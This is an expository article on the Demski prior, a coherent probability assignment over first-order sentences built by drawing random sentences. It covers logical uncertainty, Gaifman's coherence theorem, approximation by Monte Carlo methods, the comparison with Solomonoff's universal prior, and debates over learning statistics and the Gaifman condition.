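# The Demski prior: a coherent prior over logical sentences

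## Probability for statements of logic, and the problem the prior was meant to solve

The Demski prior assigns probabilities to sentences of first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics. A prior is an assignment of probabilities that a reasoner starts from and then revises in light of evidence. The method builds a theory from sentences drawn at random, with short sentences more likely to be drawn than long ones, and discards any sentence that contradicts those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the resulting theory. Abram Demski introduced the method in *Logical Prior Probability*, a paper for the 2012 conference on Artificial General Intelligence. Later work, such as the series of posts *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, uses the name "Demski prior".

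### Logical uncertainty

Probability theory usually deals with uncertainty about the world. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) contrast this with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. Their example is a computer whose program an observer knows. The observer may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss that nobody saw, in which case somebody has to look at the coin. But if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, the observer already has all the information needed and lacks only the calculation.

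People deal with uncertainty about mathematical facts all the time. Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that most people, if asked for the 10^100th digit of pi, would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one tenth, even though the digit is not random and nobody has the computing power to find it.

Ordinary probability theory rules out that answer. It requires P(A) to be at most P(B) whenever A implies B. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. This fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be equally certain that the digit is a 7. The same argument works for every theorem, however long its shortest proof. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

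The problem comes from assuming logical omniscience, which means that a reasoner who obeys the rules of probability already knows every consequence of its beliefs. Demski uses an example from the logician Haim Gaifman to show how far this is from real thinkers. Mersenne believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime, but a 1903 proof showed that it is not. Together with Mersenne's other beliefs about multiplication and primality, the mistake implies that 0 = 1. A reasoner who followed the rules could never have held these beliefs together, yet Mersenne was not a bad mathematician. Gaifman's remedy was to define probabilities only on a finite set of sentences, and to require consistency only along chains of deduction that stay inside that set. Demski instead keeps the rules of probability for the ideal assignment and lets a computer approach it gradually.

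### Coherence and complete theories

A first-order sentence combines names, functions and predicates using "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". A theory is a set of such sentences, and it is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. A proof is a finite chain of steps, each following a fixed rule of inference. The usual rules yield exactly what logically follows from the premises, so a computer given a theory's axioms can list all the theory's consequences. But no program can decide, for every sentence, whether it will appear on the list. This is called the undecidability of first-order logic. Because of it, no general method can establish that a theory is consistent, although a program can establish that a theory is inconsistent by finding a contradiction.

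Demski asks that a probability assignment "respect the logic", and spells this out in four conditions on any sentences A and B:

- (P0) A refutable sentence, meaning one whose negation is provable, has probability 0.
- (P1) A provable sentence has probability 1.
- (P2) Whenever B follows logically from A, B is at least as probable as A.
- (P3) P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

Weatherson (2003) gave these conditions in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* to define probability in a way that would also work for non-classical logics. With classical logic, they amount to the standard probability axioms. For instance, substituting not-A for B in (P3) gives P(not-A) = 1 − P(A), because "A or not-A" is provable and "A and not-A" is refutable, which makes the right-hand side 1 + 0. An assignment that meets all four conditions is coherent. An assignment can also be coherent over a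 particular theory, such as Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the natural numbers), in which case "provable" means provable from that theory's axioms.

Gaifman proved in 1964 that a coherent assignment is equivalent to a probability distribution over complete theories, where P(A) is the chance that a theory drawn from that distribution contains A. A complete theory here is a consistent theory that contains, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes a coherent assignment as a weighted mixture of all the consistent ways to give sentences truth values.

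One direction is easy to check. A complete theory drawn at random contains every theorem and no contradiction, and it contains B whenever it contains A and A implies B, which gives (P0) to (P2). For (P3), each side of the equation gets 2 if the theory contains both A and B, 1 if it contains only one of them, and 0 if it contains neither. The other direction needs compactness, the fact about first-order logic that if an infinite list of sentences cannot all be true together, some finite part of the list is already contradictory. By (P0) the conjunction of that finite part has probability 0, which allows probabilities on single sentences to extend to a distribution over infinite theories.

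Gaifman's result means that describing a way to draw a complete theory at random is enough to define a coherent assignment, and the 2012 construction does this. It also means that a coherent assignment over Peano arithmetic gives probability 1 to the correct value of each digit of pi, because every complete theory that extends Peano arithmetic contains those values. The theories differ only on sentences that the axioms leave open, such as the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. In Yuan's description, the remaining uncertainty is about which of the many structures satisfying the axioms is the "true" natural numbers.

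### What a program can compute

No program can calculate such an assignment. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) give a proof in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. The facts that theorems get probability 1 and that no program can always tell whether a sentence is a theorem are not enough to prove this, because a coherent assignment may also give probability 1 to sentences that are not theorems.

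Suppose a program could compute a coherent P over Peano arithmetic to any desired accuracy. A second program could then go through all sentences in order, choosing between each sentence and its negation. The probabilities of the first sentence and its negation sum to 1, so at least one is positive. The second program would compute both with increasing accuracy until it confirmed that one was positive, and keep that one. It would treat each later sentence the same way, using the joint probability of each option with everything kept so far, and again at least one of the two must be positive. No finite set of kept sentences is refutable, because refutable sentences have probability 0. The kept sentences would therefore form a complete, consistent extension of Peano arithmetic whose membership a program can decide, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. *Embedded Agency* (2019)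 describes the result as a forced choice between an uncomputable distribution and an inconsistent one.

A coherent assignment can meet the weaker demand of being approximable, which means that some program's successive estimates converge to each probability, with no known bound on the error at any stage. Mercier and colleagues show that approximable coherent assignments over arithmetic exist, using a classical construction. The construction goes through the sentences in order and adds each one unless it contradicts those already added, in which case it adds the negation. A program cannot confirm that a sentence is free of contradictions, but it can provisionally treat it as such and revise the choice if a contradiction turns up. For each sentence, the revisions eventually stop. The result is one complete theory, and assigning probability 1 to every sentence in it and 0 to every other sentence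 is coherent.

It is also useless as a prior, since new evidence can never change a probability of 0 or 1. Mixing several such theories with different weights fixes this. So it is not hard to make a prior both approximable and coherent, and the interesting question is which mixture to choose.

Researchers disagree about how useful approximability is. Mercier and colleagues think it is of very little use, because at no finite stage does anyone know how close the estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low. For finite reasoners, they write, "a miss here is as good as a mile". But Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues credit Demski with proposing the study of algorithms that approximate coherent assignments, and they built on the proposal. *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* helps clarify the disagreement by distinguishing a logical prior from logical uncertainty. A logical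 prior is an assignment of degrees of belief to sentences, usually a coherent one. Logical uncertainty is the problem of predicting under a time limit, when one cannot use everything one knows. The Demski prior is a logical prior, so it can help with logical uncertainty only through the estimates made while approximating it, and the coherence of the limit does not constrain any single estimate.

### The universal prior, and why it does not fit sentences

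For the choice of mixture Demski had a model in Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which favors simple explanations. Its central object is the universal prior M, a distribution over sequences of bits. Take a universal computer, one that can imitate any other computer once it has read a suitable finite string of instructions. Feed it an endless stream of random bits, as if from coin tosses, and look at what it prints. M(x) is the chance that the output begins with x. A random stream starts with a given program of k bits with probability 2^−k, so sequences that some short program can produce are far likelier than the rest. (Strictly, M is a "semimeasure", because some programs stop printing and the probabilities then add up to less than 1.)

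M is attractive chiefly because it has a property that Demski calls multiplicative dominance. For every computable distribution Q over sequences, there is a constant α > 0 such that M(x) > αQ(x) for all x. Roughly, for any given Q, a reasoner who uses M needs at most a fixed amount of extra evidence to reach any conclusion that a reasoner using Q would reach.

One could use M directly by numbering the sentences, as Gödel did, and letting the nth bit of a sequence record whether the nth sentence is true. Conditioning M on the bits for the sentences one has accepted would then give the probabilities of the others. Demski gives two reasons against this.

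The definition of M does not specify that the bits represent sentences. Many of the programs that make up M produce output that breaks the laws of logic, so M assigns some probability to the negation of an already accepted sentence, when that probability should be 0. For the same reason, M assigns the consequences of accepted sentences a probability below 1.

The other difficulty is that the programs in M print their bits in order, starting with bit 1, while the consequences of a theory can't in general be listed in numerical order, because the consequence relation is undecidable. A proof of sentence 4,000 may turn up long before anything settles sentence 40. Demski considers repairing M by letting programs print pairs, each consisting of a position and a bit, in any order. But then a program may print a 1 for position 40 and later a 0. One could keep the earlier pair, discard the whole program,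 or use the latest pair. Each option gives a prior at least as powerful as the one before, and the last is so powerful that no program can approximate it. None of them makes the bits respect the logical relations between the sentences they represent.

On the forum LessWrong, cousin_it (2018) argued in *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)* that these problems might not be real. The proposal was to search mechanically through all proofs in Peano arithmetic and condition M on each result as it came in. Provable sentences would then reach probability 1 by the time their proofs appeared. cousin_it argued that they would probably do so much sooner, because M picks up any computable regularity, including those of logic.

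Vanessa Kosoy replied that nobody had proved this. If a computable rule makes two future bits i and j equal, the known results show only that M predicts the later bit correctly after seeing everything before it, not that M gives both bits the same probability while both are still to come. cousin_it withdrew the claim and gave an example where the intuition fails for priors in general. The prior in the example is an equal mixture of "even bits are 0, odd bits are random" and "odd bits are 0, even bits are random". If every observed bit is 0, the probability of "all even bits are 0" alternates between one third and one half forever, even though the statement fits all the data.

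Wei Dai's objection in the same discussion would apply even if the learning worked. A short program can search all proofs up to some enormous length, print the answers it finds and toss a coin for the remaining sentences. Such a program fits the data as well as anything of comparable length, so M would concentrate on programs of this kind. The reasoner would have learned to search for proofs by brute force, but nothing about the sentences that the search can't settle.

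### From the 2009 message to the 2012 paper

Demski had been looking for a logical counterpart to M for some years. On 21 September 2009, in a message titled *prior over assertions* to a small mailing list on logic, Demski (2009) asked what a simplicity prior over logically stated beliefs might look like. The message compares two obstacles. The first is that a program may run forever without producing an answer, but one can still approximate M from below by adding a program's weight to the total whenever it turns out to print a given sequence. Logical theories face a further obstacle, since a theory that has already yielded results may later yield a contradiction, and its weight must then be removed.

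A correspondent, Yan King Yin, guessed that the two priors were equivalent because a fixed program could translate logic programs into Turing machines. Demski asked in reply how the program would translate a contradiction. He compared first-order logic to a machine that has no "halt" command but has a "self-destruct" command that withdraws all its output, so no result is ever certain to be final.

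Demski had feared that these withdrawals would stop the estimates from converging, but found that they do not. Each theory's weight is added at most once and removed at most once, so for any N, the N shortest theories all reach their final state after some finite time. The remaining error comes from longer theories, whose total weight shrinks as N grows. The theorem of Mercier and colleagues explains why some such withdrawals are unavoidable over arithmetic. If the estimates of P(A) and P(not-A) only ever rose toward their true values, they would bound P(A) from below and above, because the two probabilities sum to 1, and this would make P(A) computable.

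The message left open how to make the prior obey the probability axioms. A finite theory typically leaves many sentences undecided, so the weights of the theories that imply A and those that imply not-A need not sum to 1. In the 2012 paper, Demski solved this by continuing the random drawing indefinitely, so that every sentence is eventually decided.

The paper opens with three motives. Demski hoped that priors over logics would help us study realistic reasoning, because probabilistic reasoning over sentences has a structure of inference that is harder to see in priors over programs. Logical theories may also be easier to examine than other representations of knowledge, which would make them worth learning regardless of how well they predict. Finally, the prior might benefit even someone who cares only about accurate prediction.

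Later in the paper, Demski adds a more specific hope that the prior could help formalize how people reason about mathematical conjectures. Programs such as AM and Graffiti had been quite successful at producing conjectures, but it was hard to give a Bayesian account of what they were doing. Demski thinks Solomonoff's approach helps little with this, because it is not easy to pick out a single belief from a model that is an algorithm, and the problem of holding contradictory beliefs, as Mersenne did, does not arise.

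## How the prior is built from random sentences, and how it can be approximated

### Drawing a theory at random

The construction draws random sentences from a distribution G, which Demski defines with a simple random grammar. The grammar builds a sentence one piece at a time, choosing each piece ("and", "not", "for all", a predicate, a variable and so on) with a fixed probability. The language has infinitely many variables, predicates and functions, which differ only in their numbers, so the grammar must also write numbers. It writes them digit by digit, with a chance of 1/11 for each of the ten digits and 1/11 for stopping. Each choice multiplies the sentence's probability by a factor below 1, which makes long sentences rarer than short ones, but every sentence has a positive probability.

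The process then runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty theory.
2. Draw a sentence from G, independently of all earlier draws.
3. If the sentence contradicts itself or the sentences already in the theory, discard it. Otherwise add it.
4. Return to step 2, and continue forever.

P_L(S) is the probability that this process adds S at some point.

The process never stops, but with probability 1 it settles any given sentence A after finitely many draws. A consistent theory cannot contradict both A and not-A, so at every stage the process would accept at least one of them if it were drawn. Let g be the smaller of G(A) and G(not-A). Each draw has a chance of at least g of settling A, so the chance that A is still open after n draws is at most (1 − g)^n, which shrinks to 0 as n grows. The limiting theory is therefore complete with probability 1.

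The first draw is S with probability G(S), and the process keeps it unless S contradicts itself. So P_L(S) is at least G(S) for every consistent S. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop, lists a bound of this kind among the properties of a good prior, because a reasoner should not give a negligible probability to a statement that might turn out to be true. Hahn restates the process with G proportional to 2^−length and skips any sentence that already follows from the theory. This doesn't change the probabilities, since such sentences add nothing to what the theory implies. Hahn also restricts the process to the finite stock of sentences that a mathematician might keep in mind. A program can then calculate the probabilities, though Hahn doubts that it could do so quickly.

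### Why the result is coherent

Demski's Theorem 1 states that P_L satisfies the four conditions for coherence, (P0) to (P3).

- (P0) A refutable sentence contradicts itself, so the process never adds it and its probability is 0.
- (P1) A provable sentence never contradicts a consistent theory. The process adds it the first time it comes up, and with endless draws it comes up with probability 1.
- (P2) Suppose A implies B and the theory contains A. The theory then implies B, so adding B can never cause a contradiction, and B eventually gets in. Apart from cases with total probability 0, every theory that contains A also contains B, so P_L(B) is at least P_L(A).
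- (P3) With probability 1 the theory is complete, and (P3) holds for any complete theory drawn at random, because each side of the equation counts how many of A and B the theory contains. (Demski's own proof works instead from the chance that at least one of A and B gets in. Its last line subtracts P_L(A or B) where it should subtract P_L(A and B), an evident slip.)

### A worked example

A small example shows how the order of draws affects the probabilities. Let a and b be two statements with no logical connection. Suppose G draws each of a and not-a with probability 0.3, and each of b, not-b, (a and b) and not-(a and b) with probability 0.1. The table lists the possible first draws and the probabilities that follow from each.

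| First draw | Chance | a | b | a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| not-a | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| not-b | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| a and b | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| not-"a and b" | 0.1 | 0.4375 | 0.3125 | 0 |

The entry 0.4375 is the probability of a once the theory contains not-"a and b". From then on, the process rejects "a and b", and drawing not-"a and b" again changes nothing, so only the other four sentences matter. Their total probability is 0.8. Drawing a (0.3) makes a true. Drawing not-a (0.3) makes it false, and so does drawing b (0.1), because a and b cannot both hold. Drawing not-b (0.1) leaves a open, and after that a and not-a are equally likely to come up first. The probability of a is therefore (0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5)/0.8 = 0.35/0.8 = 0.4375.

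Weighting each row by its chance gives

P(a) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4375 = 0.54375.

The same calculation gives P(b) = 0.53125 and P(a and b) = 0.30. By (P3), P(a or b) = 0.54375 + 0.53125 − 0.30 = 0.775. Because this small G never draws "a or b" itself, 0.775 is the probability that the theory implies it.

P(a) is above one half even though G gives a and not-a the same probability, because "a and b" implies a, whereas its negation only makes a somewhat less likely. The prior therefore depends on which compound sentences G can draw, as well as on the probabilities G gives to a and not-a.

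The example also shows that conditioning on a sentence differs from starting with it in the theory. Demski defines conditional probability in the usual way, as P_L(B | A) = P_L(A and B)/P_L(A), so the probability of b given a is 0.30/0.54375, or about 0.55. If the process starts with a already in the theory, the probability of b is exactly 0.5. Conditioning gives a higher probability because it counts every way a could have entered the theory, including those where the process added "a and b" first, which also implies b. Both methods give coherent priors over the theories that contain a, but the priors are different.

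### Why nobody can run the exact process

No program can carry out step 3 in general, because no program can always establish that a set of sentences is consistent. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty: A Modification to the Demski Prior* notes that the corresponding step in a later version needs a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. The oracle could be applied to a program that searches for a contradiction and stops only if it finds one.

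A cleverer procedure cannot get around this. Bienvenu and Porter (2014), in *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes*, discuss a known result that no algorithm, even one that tosses coins, has a positive chance of writing out a complete, consistent extension of Peano arithmetic. They also prove that the chance of getting the first n answers right falls to 0 at a computable rate as n grows.

The result still applies to Demski's process, even though the process starts with no axioms. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, but a single sentence in a richer vocabulary can imply them all. If that sentence is consistent, P_L gives it a positive probability. A program that ran the exact process would therefore have a positive chance of writing out a complete extension of Peano arithmetic, which no program can have.

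This result covers only algorithms that cannot revise their answers. Demski's approximation depends on revision, which can let a program do better.

### The Monte Carlo approximation

A Monte Carlo method estimates a probability by running a random process many times and counting the outcomes. To estimate P_L(A), Demski's program keeps a count y of the runs that ended with A, a count n of those that ended with not-A, and a time limit t. All three start at 1. Each run begins with an empty list and repeats the following steps until the list contains A or not-A:

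1. Draw a sentence from G and append it to the list.
2. Search for a contradiction in the list for time t.
3. If the search finds one, remove the sentence just added.

The program then adds 1 to y or to n, adds 1 to t, and starts the next run. The estimate is y/(y + n). The program can search for contradictions in any way that would eventually find one if it exists. It must also be able to draw from G, which the random grammar allows.

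Demski states in Theorem 2 that y/(y + n) approaches P_L(A). Demski argues that every contradiction can be found in finite time, so the chance of an undetected one approaches zero as t grows, while the chance of a consistent list does not fall. Eventually nearly all the counted lists are consistent, and these have the same probabilities as in the exact process.

The details follow from comparing the program with the exact process on the same endless stream of draws. The exact process settles A after finitely many draws, so by then it has rejected only finitely many sentences, each because of a contradiction with a finite proof. Once t is large enough for the program's search to find all these proofs, the program makes the same choices and records the same answer. As t grows, the proportion of streams for which it is large enough approaches 1, so the chance that a run ends with A approaches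 P_L(A), and so does the average over many independent runs.

This proof assumes that the program does what Demski's prose describes, but the printed code differs in one respect. Its inner loop ends as soon as the latest draw is A or not-A, even if the program has just removed that sentence because of a contradiction. The outcome of a run then depends only on which of the two is drawn first, so the estimate approaches G(A)/(G(A) + G(not-A)). In the worked example, this would give "a and b" a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.30, and in general it would give contradictions a positive probability. Ending the run only when A or not-A has stayed on the list after the check, as the prose describes, fixes this.

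Even with this correction, a run can continue forever. Suppose that t allows proofs of up to 100 steps, and that the list implies A by one 60-step proof and not-A by another. The list is inconsistent, but showing this takes about 120 steps, so the search misses it. When A comes up, the search finds a contradiction within the limit, because the list already implies not-A, and the program removes A. It removes not-A for the corresponding reason. The program removes only the latest sentence, so the sentences that cause the inconsistency stay on the list. Since t rises only between runs, it stays too low for the search to find the inconsistency, and the run continues without changing the estimate.

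Theorem 2 therefore holds only if no run gets stuck in this way. One solution is to let t also rise during a run, and to restart the run whenever the search finds a contradiction among the sentences already kept. The search then eventually finds any hidden contradiction, and restarts become rare as t grows. Garrabrant and colleagues prevented the problem in 2016 with a checker that also rejects a list if, for some sentence, the list fails both when the sentence is added and when its negation is added.

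The method's estimates depend on chance, but a probability is approximable only if a deterministic program can approximate it. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty: A Modification to the Demski Prior* shows how to remove the randomness for the later version, and the same technique works here. The program goes through the possible sequences of random choices until the remaining ones have a total probability below 2^−t, and adds up the probabilities of the sequences that lead to A.

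### Estimates that rise and fall

Estimates of Solomonoff's universal prior M never decrease, because a program's weight stays in the total once added. Each estimate is therefore a lower bound on M.

Estimates of P_L have no such guarantee. Suppose the shortest refutation of A takes a million steps. Early runs may keep A and count in its favor, but once t is large enough, no run keeps it, and its estimate falls toward 0. The early runs that kept A also rejected any sentence that obviously conflicted with it, so the estimates for those sentences start too low and rise later. As *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out, estimates of this kind need not get closer to the correct value at each step.

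M's one-sided estimates, however, are possible only because its probabilities can add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, prove that if M is rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1, no program can approximate the result from below or from above. The same is true of the conditional probabilities that M gives for the next bits, given those already seen. Anyone who uses M to make predictions therefore loses this advantage and has to rely on estimates that may move in either direction, as with P_L.

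### Comparison with priors on bit sequences

In his 2009 message, Demski asked whether a prior over logical theories would be equivalent to Solomonoff's. The 2012 paper instead compares P_L with the three repaired versions of M, in which programs print bits with their positions, in any order. When a program prints conflicting bits for a position, M′1 uses the first bit, M′2 discards the program, and M′3 uses the last bit. A program that keeps changing a bit forever contributes nothing to M′3 for that position.

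M′1 multiplicatively dominates M, and each later prior multiplicatively dominates the one before it. M′1 allows programs that print their bits in order, as M requires. M′2 covers everything in M′1 because one can give any program a filter that blocks a second bit for the same position. In M′3, a program that switches every bit back and forth forever has the same effect as a discarded program. Demski conjectures that none of these relations holds in reverse.

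No program can approximate M′3. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber studied machines that can also edit their earlier output. He proved that no program can determine which of these machines will eventually settle on an output, even if the program can change its answer finitely many times. The paper also includes a proof by Marcus Hutter that no approximable distribution dominates all approximable distributions. P_L is approximable, so no computable choice of G could make it dominate all approximable priors the way M dominates all computable ones.

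To compare P_L with these priors, Demski has to use P_L to predict bits. The constant f1 stands for the whole sequence, the function f2 puts a 0 at the front of a sequence, and the function f3 puts a 1 there. The statement that the sequence begins with 0011 is then f1 = f2(f2(f3(f3(f4)))), where f4 stands for the rest. The resulting prior, which Demski calls P_LS, gives a string of bits the probability that P_L gives the corresponding statement.

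The encoding needs axioms, which the paper omits, stating that f2 and f3 never give the same result and that each gives different results for different inputs. Without these axioms, f2 and f3 are only symbols, and the same sequence could begin with both 0 and 1. The encoding should also replace the constant f4 with "some sequence", because the remainder changes as more bits arrive. A single consistent sentence can express the axioms, so P_L gives it a positive probability and one can condition on it.

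Demski conjectures that P_LS and M′2 are exponentially equivalent, meaning that each exponentially dominates the other. P1 exponentially dominates P2 if there are constants α > 0 and β > 0 such that P1(x) > αP2(x)^β for all x. Roughly, a reasoner who uses P1 needs at most a constant multiple of the evidence that a reasoner who uses P2 needs to reach the same conclusion, whereas multiplicative dominance allows only a constant extra amount.

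One half of the argument is that P_LS dominates M′2. Sentences of first-order logic can describe the steps of a computation, so for every program in M′2 there is a finite theory that implies the bits it prints. If the program prints conflicting bits, the theory is inconsistent and the process rejects it. The theory's length grows in proportion to the program's, and each symbol reduces the theory's probability by some factor. For example, if encoding each bit of the program takes the equivalent of five random bits in the theory, a program with weight 2^−100 becomes a theory with probability of about 2^−500. Demski therefore expects exponential dominance but not multiplicative dominance.

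For the other half, Demski imagines a program that reads an endless stream of random bits, interprets it as sentences, and prints every pair that follows from them. M′2 includes this program and would discard the inconsistent theories when they produced conflicting pairs.

This argument has a gap, because an endless stream of independent draws from G almost certainly contains some sentence together with its negation, so M′2 would discard practically every stream. The process behind P_L rejects only the sentence that causes the conflict, but a program cannot do the same without knowing which sets of sentences are consistent. The program could instead stop reading after a finite number of sentences. Every finite consistent theory would then contribute, but with different weights from those in P_L, so showing that the dominance still holds would require a further proof. Demski calls the whole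 development "insufficiently formal" and leaves the equivalence as a conjecture.

Even if the conjecture is true, its guarantee is weak when the bits are random. If the bits follow a deterministic computable rule, the distribution Q that is certain of this rule gives probability 1 to every observed string, and 1^β is still 1. The probability that P_LS gives the observed string would then never fall below some fixed positive value, so its predictions would have to approach certainty. But if the bits come from a fair coin, the correct probability for n bits is 2^−n. With β = 2, the guarantee allows P_LS to go as low as about 2^−2n, which is the probability it would give the string if it gave every observed bit a probability of one quarter.

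*A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* suggests that predictions from random sequences may indeed be poor. The post applies the later version of the prior, which draws programs instead of sentences, to a coin that lands on "true" 30% of the time. Programs that predict every flip make mistakes, so each flip eliminates a fixed proportion of them on average. Programs that make no prediction before flip N have had no chance to be wrong. Their total weight shrinks much more slowly as N grows, so they eventually outweigh the programs that have learned the 30% rate. The post describes this as a proof sketch with a gap, because it does not cover programs that predict only some of the earlier flips. According to the post, a similar argument should also apply to the original prior.

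## What the prior learns from statistics, examples and proofs

The doubt about the biased coin concerns a reasoner who has to infer a frequency from data. Paul Christiano noticed a difficulty that arises even when the reasoner is told the frequency.

### Statistics

Christiano raised the problem at MIRI's December 2013 workshop, and Hahn wrote it up. Suppose the statements φ(1), φ(2), φ(3) and so on are logically unrelated, and G draws each as often as its negation. P_L then gives each a probability of one half. After conditioning on the statement that exactly 90% of the first 10^100 are true, a reasonable prior should give each of those 10^100 statements a probability of about 0.9, because nothing distinguishes them from one another.

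Hahn argues that P_L does not. The process settles the statements by effectively tossing a fair coin for each until it has made 10^99 of them false. This takes about 2 × 10^99 tosses, after which it has to make the remaining 8 × 10^99 true. If the process reached the statements in a uniformly random order, each would have a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. But G favors short sentences, so the process tends to reach statements with short descriptions early, while the tosses are still fair. Those statements get a probability of about 0.5, which makes them five times as likely to be exceptions as the average statement. They include φ(1), but also statements about huge numbers that have a short formula, such as the number formed by the last hundred digits of the integer part of 7^7^7^7 × π.

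A commenter in the online discussion objected that Hahn had rerun the sampling with the 90% statement already in place, which is not the same as conditioning on it. If the process draws only the φ's and their negations, every combination of truth values is equally likely. Conditioning removes the combinations in which the 90% statement is false and leaves the rest equally likely, so each φ has probability exactly 0.9.

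Hahn replied with a smaller case in which the process can also draw the statistical statement. Let a, b and c be unrelated statements, and let q be "exactly one of a, b, c is true". Suppose the process settles a, then q, then b, then c, and tosses a fair coin whenever the earlier results leave a choice. With probability 1/4 it gets a and q, which forces b and c to be false. With probability 1/4 it gets not-a and q, and then b and c are equally likely to be the true one. Given q, a therefore has probability 1/2, and b and c have 1/4 each. If the process settles q last, the eight combinations of a, b and c are equally likely. Exactly three of them make q true, so given q each statement has probability 1/3, as the commenter expected.

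P_L is a mixture of many such orders. With 10^100 statements, fair tosses have a chance of only about e^(−0.37 × 10^100) of coming out at exactly 90%. The chance of drawing the 90% statement early is small too, but far larger. So after conditioning, almost all the weight is on runs that drew the 90% statement, or something that implies it, before settling most of the φ's. The commenter is right about what conditioning means, but we can learn little about P_L from the symmetric case.

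Demski's defense relies on the runs that drew other sentences. For example, "φ(n) is true exactly when n is not a multiple of 10" is short and implies the 90% statement, so conditioning on that statement makes the sentence much more probable. Demski thought Hahn had estimated the probability of φ(n) from a narrow and unrepresentative subset of the theories.

Hahn then asked about data with no simple rule, such as a long, patternless sequence in which 90% of the statements are true. Demski answered that a theory can imply a frequency without fixing the individual cases. For example, it might contain the rule that φ(n) is true whenever at least one of two otherwise unconstrained statements, F(n) and H(n), is true. This gives φ(n) a probability of about 3/4, and more elaborate rules bring the probability closer to 0.9. Demski expected theories of this kind to dominate eventually, but conceded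 that the probabilities of the simpler statements might still end up nearer to 0.5.

Hahn thinks the most promising repair is to condition instead on the statement that a φ(i) drawn at random according to G is true with probability 90%. Short statements would then count for more in the average. However, the language has no way to refer to G, so this would require new symbols and a stronger definition of coherence. Another suggestion was to draw sentences uniformly from a finite set. That removes the bias toward short statements, but also the preference for simple theories, which was the reason for using G.

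### Examples

P_L does better at learning a general rule from its instances, at least at predicting further instances. Suppose "all x have Q" has a positive prior probability p, and let E(n) be the statement that the first n instances have Q. The generalization implies every E(n), so P(E(n)) never falls below p. It also never increases with n, so it approaches some limit L ≥ p. Given that the first n instances have Q, the probability that the next one does is P(E(n+1))/P(E(n)), which approaches L/L = 1.

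The probability of the generalization itself is p/P(E(n)), which rises toward p/L as instances come in. This limit is 1 only if L equals p. With p = 0.02 and L = 0.025, for example, it is 0.8. The other 0.2 belongs to theories that contain every instance and also the sentence "some x lacks Q". Such a theory can be consistent in first-order logic, because a proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of the instances.

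The consistency of Peano arithmetic is a case of this kind. It amounts to the statement that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from the Peano axioms. A program can check any given number, so Peano arithmetic, if consistent, proves each instance. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it does not prove the generalization. Conditioning P_L on a single sentence that implies the Peano axioms and nothing further about numbers gives every instance probability 1 from the outset, so checking more numbers changes nothing. The generalization's probability stays below 1, because its negation is consistent with the axioms and P_L gives every consistent sentence S probability at least G(S).

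Demski acknowledged this limitation in the 2012 paper, noting that it fits the semantics of first-order logic but seems undesirable in other cases. The natural numbers are one such case, because counting up from 0 eventually reaches each of them, and a counterexample would have to be one of them.

The Gaifman condition closes the gap by requiring L to equal p. In symbols,

P(for all x, Q(x)) = lim P(Q(0) and Q(1) and … and Q(n)) as n → ∞.

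Hutter, Ng and colleagues proved in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) that conditioning on a generalization's instances brings its probability to 1 in the limit exactly when this equation holds for it and its prior probability is positive. They also constructed a prior that satisfies the condition for every generalization. It can learn any generalization that is true in some model where every false generalization has a counterexample the language can name. But they showed that no such prior can give positive probability to every consistent sentence, which P_L does. For instance, a sentence that combines the axioms of arithmetic with "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is consistent, but the Gaifman condition forces its probability to 0.

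Demski thought the Gaifman condition was probably a bad idea, and explained why in *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*, a mailing-list thread that Laurent (2013) started. Suppose a prior satisfies the Gaifman condition, and we condition it on the true basic facts of arithmetic, such as 2 + 3 = 5. Every true sentence with one quantifier then gets probability 1. If the quantifier is "there exists", the sentence follows from a true example. If it is "for all", every instance has probability 1, so the sentence does too by the Gaifman condition. All sentences with one quantifier therefore have the correct probability, and the same argument extends this to sentences with two quantifiers, then three, and so on. The prior ends up giving probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one.

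No approximable prior can give probability 1 to exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. A formula of arithmetic can describe what a program's estimates converge to, but Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences. Mercier and colleagues give a formal version of this argument for Peano arithmetic. They also show that the Gaifman condition holds automatically in models where every object has a name, so anyone who considers only such models has already accepted the condition.

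Marcus Hutter replied to Demski that the prior is a model of induction and was never meant to capture uncertainty about true but unprovable statements. He argued that someone unsure whether 1 + 1 = 2 should treat the Peano axioms as hypotheses and arithmetical facts as data, and the probability of the axioms would then converge to 1. He also described the prior as a "theoretical gold standard" to approximate, like Solomonoff's. He granted that it is much further from computable than Solomonoff's, but considered it a more powerful form of induction. He knew of no other method that learned generalizations properly, and thought that any approximation would have to preserve the condition at least for hypotheses of practical interest.

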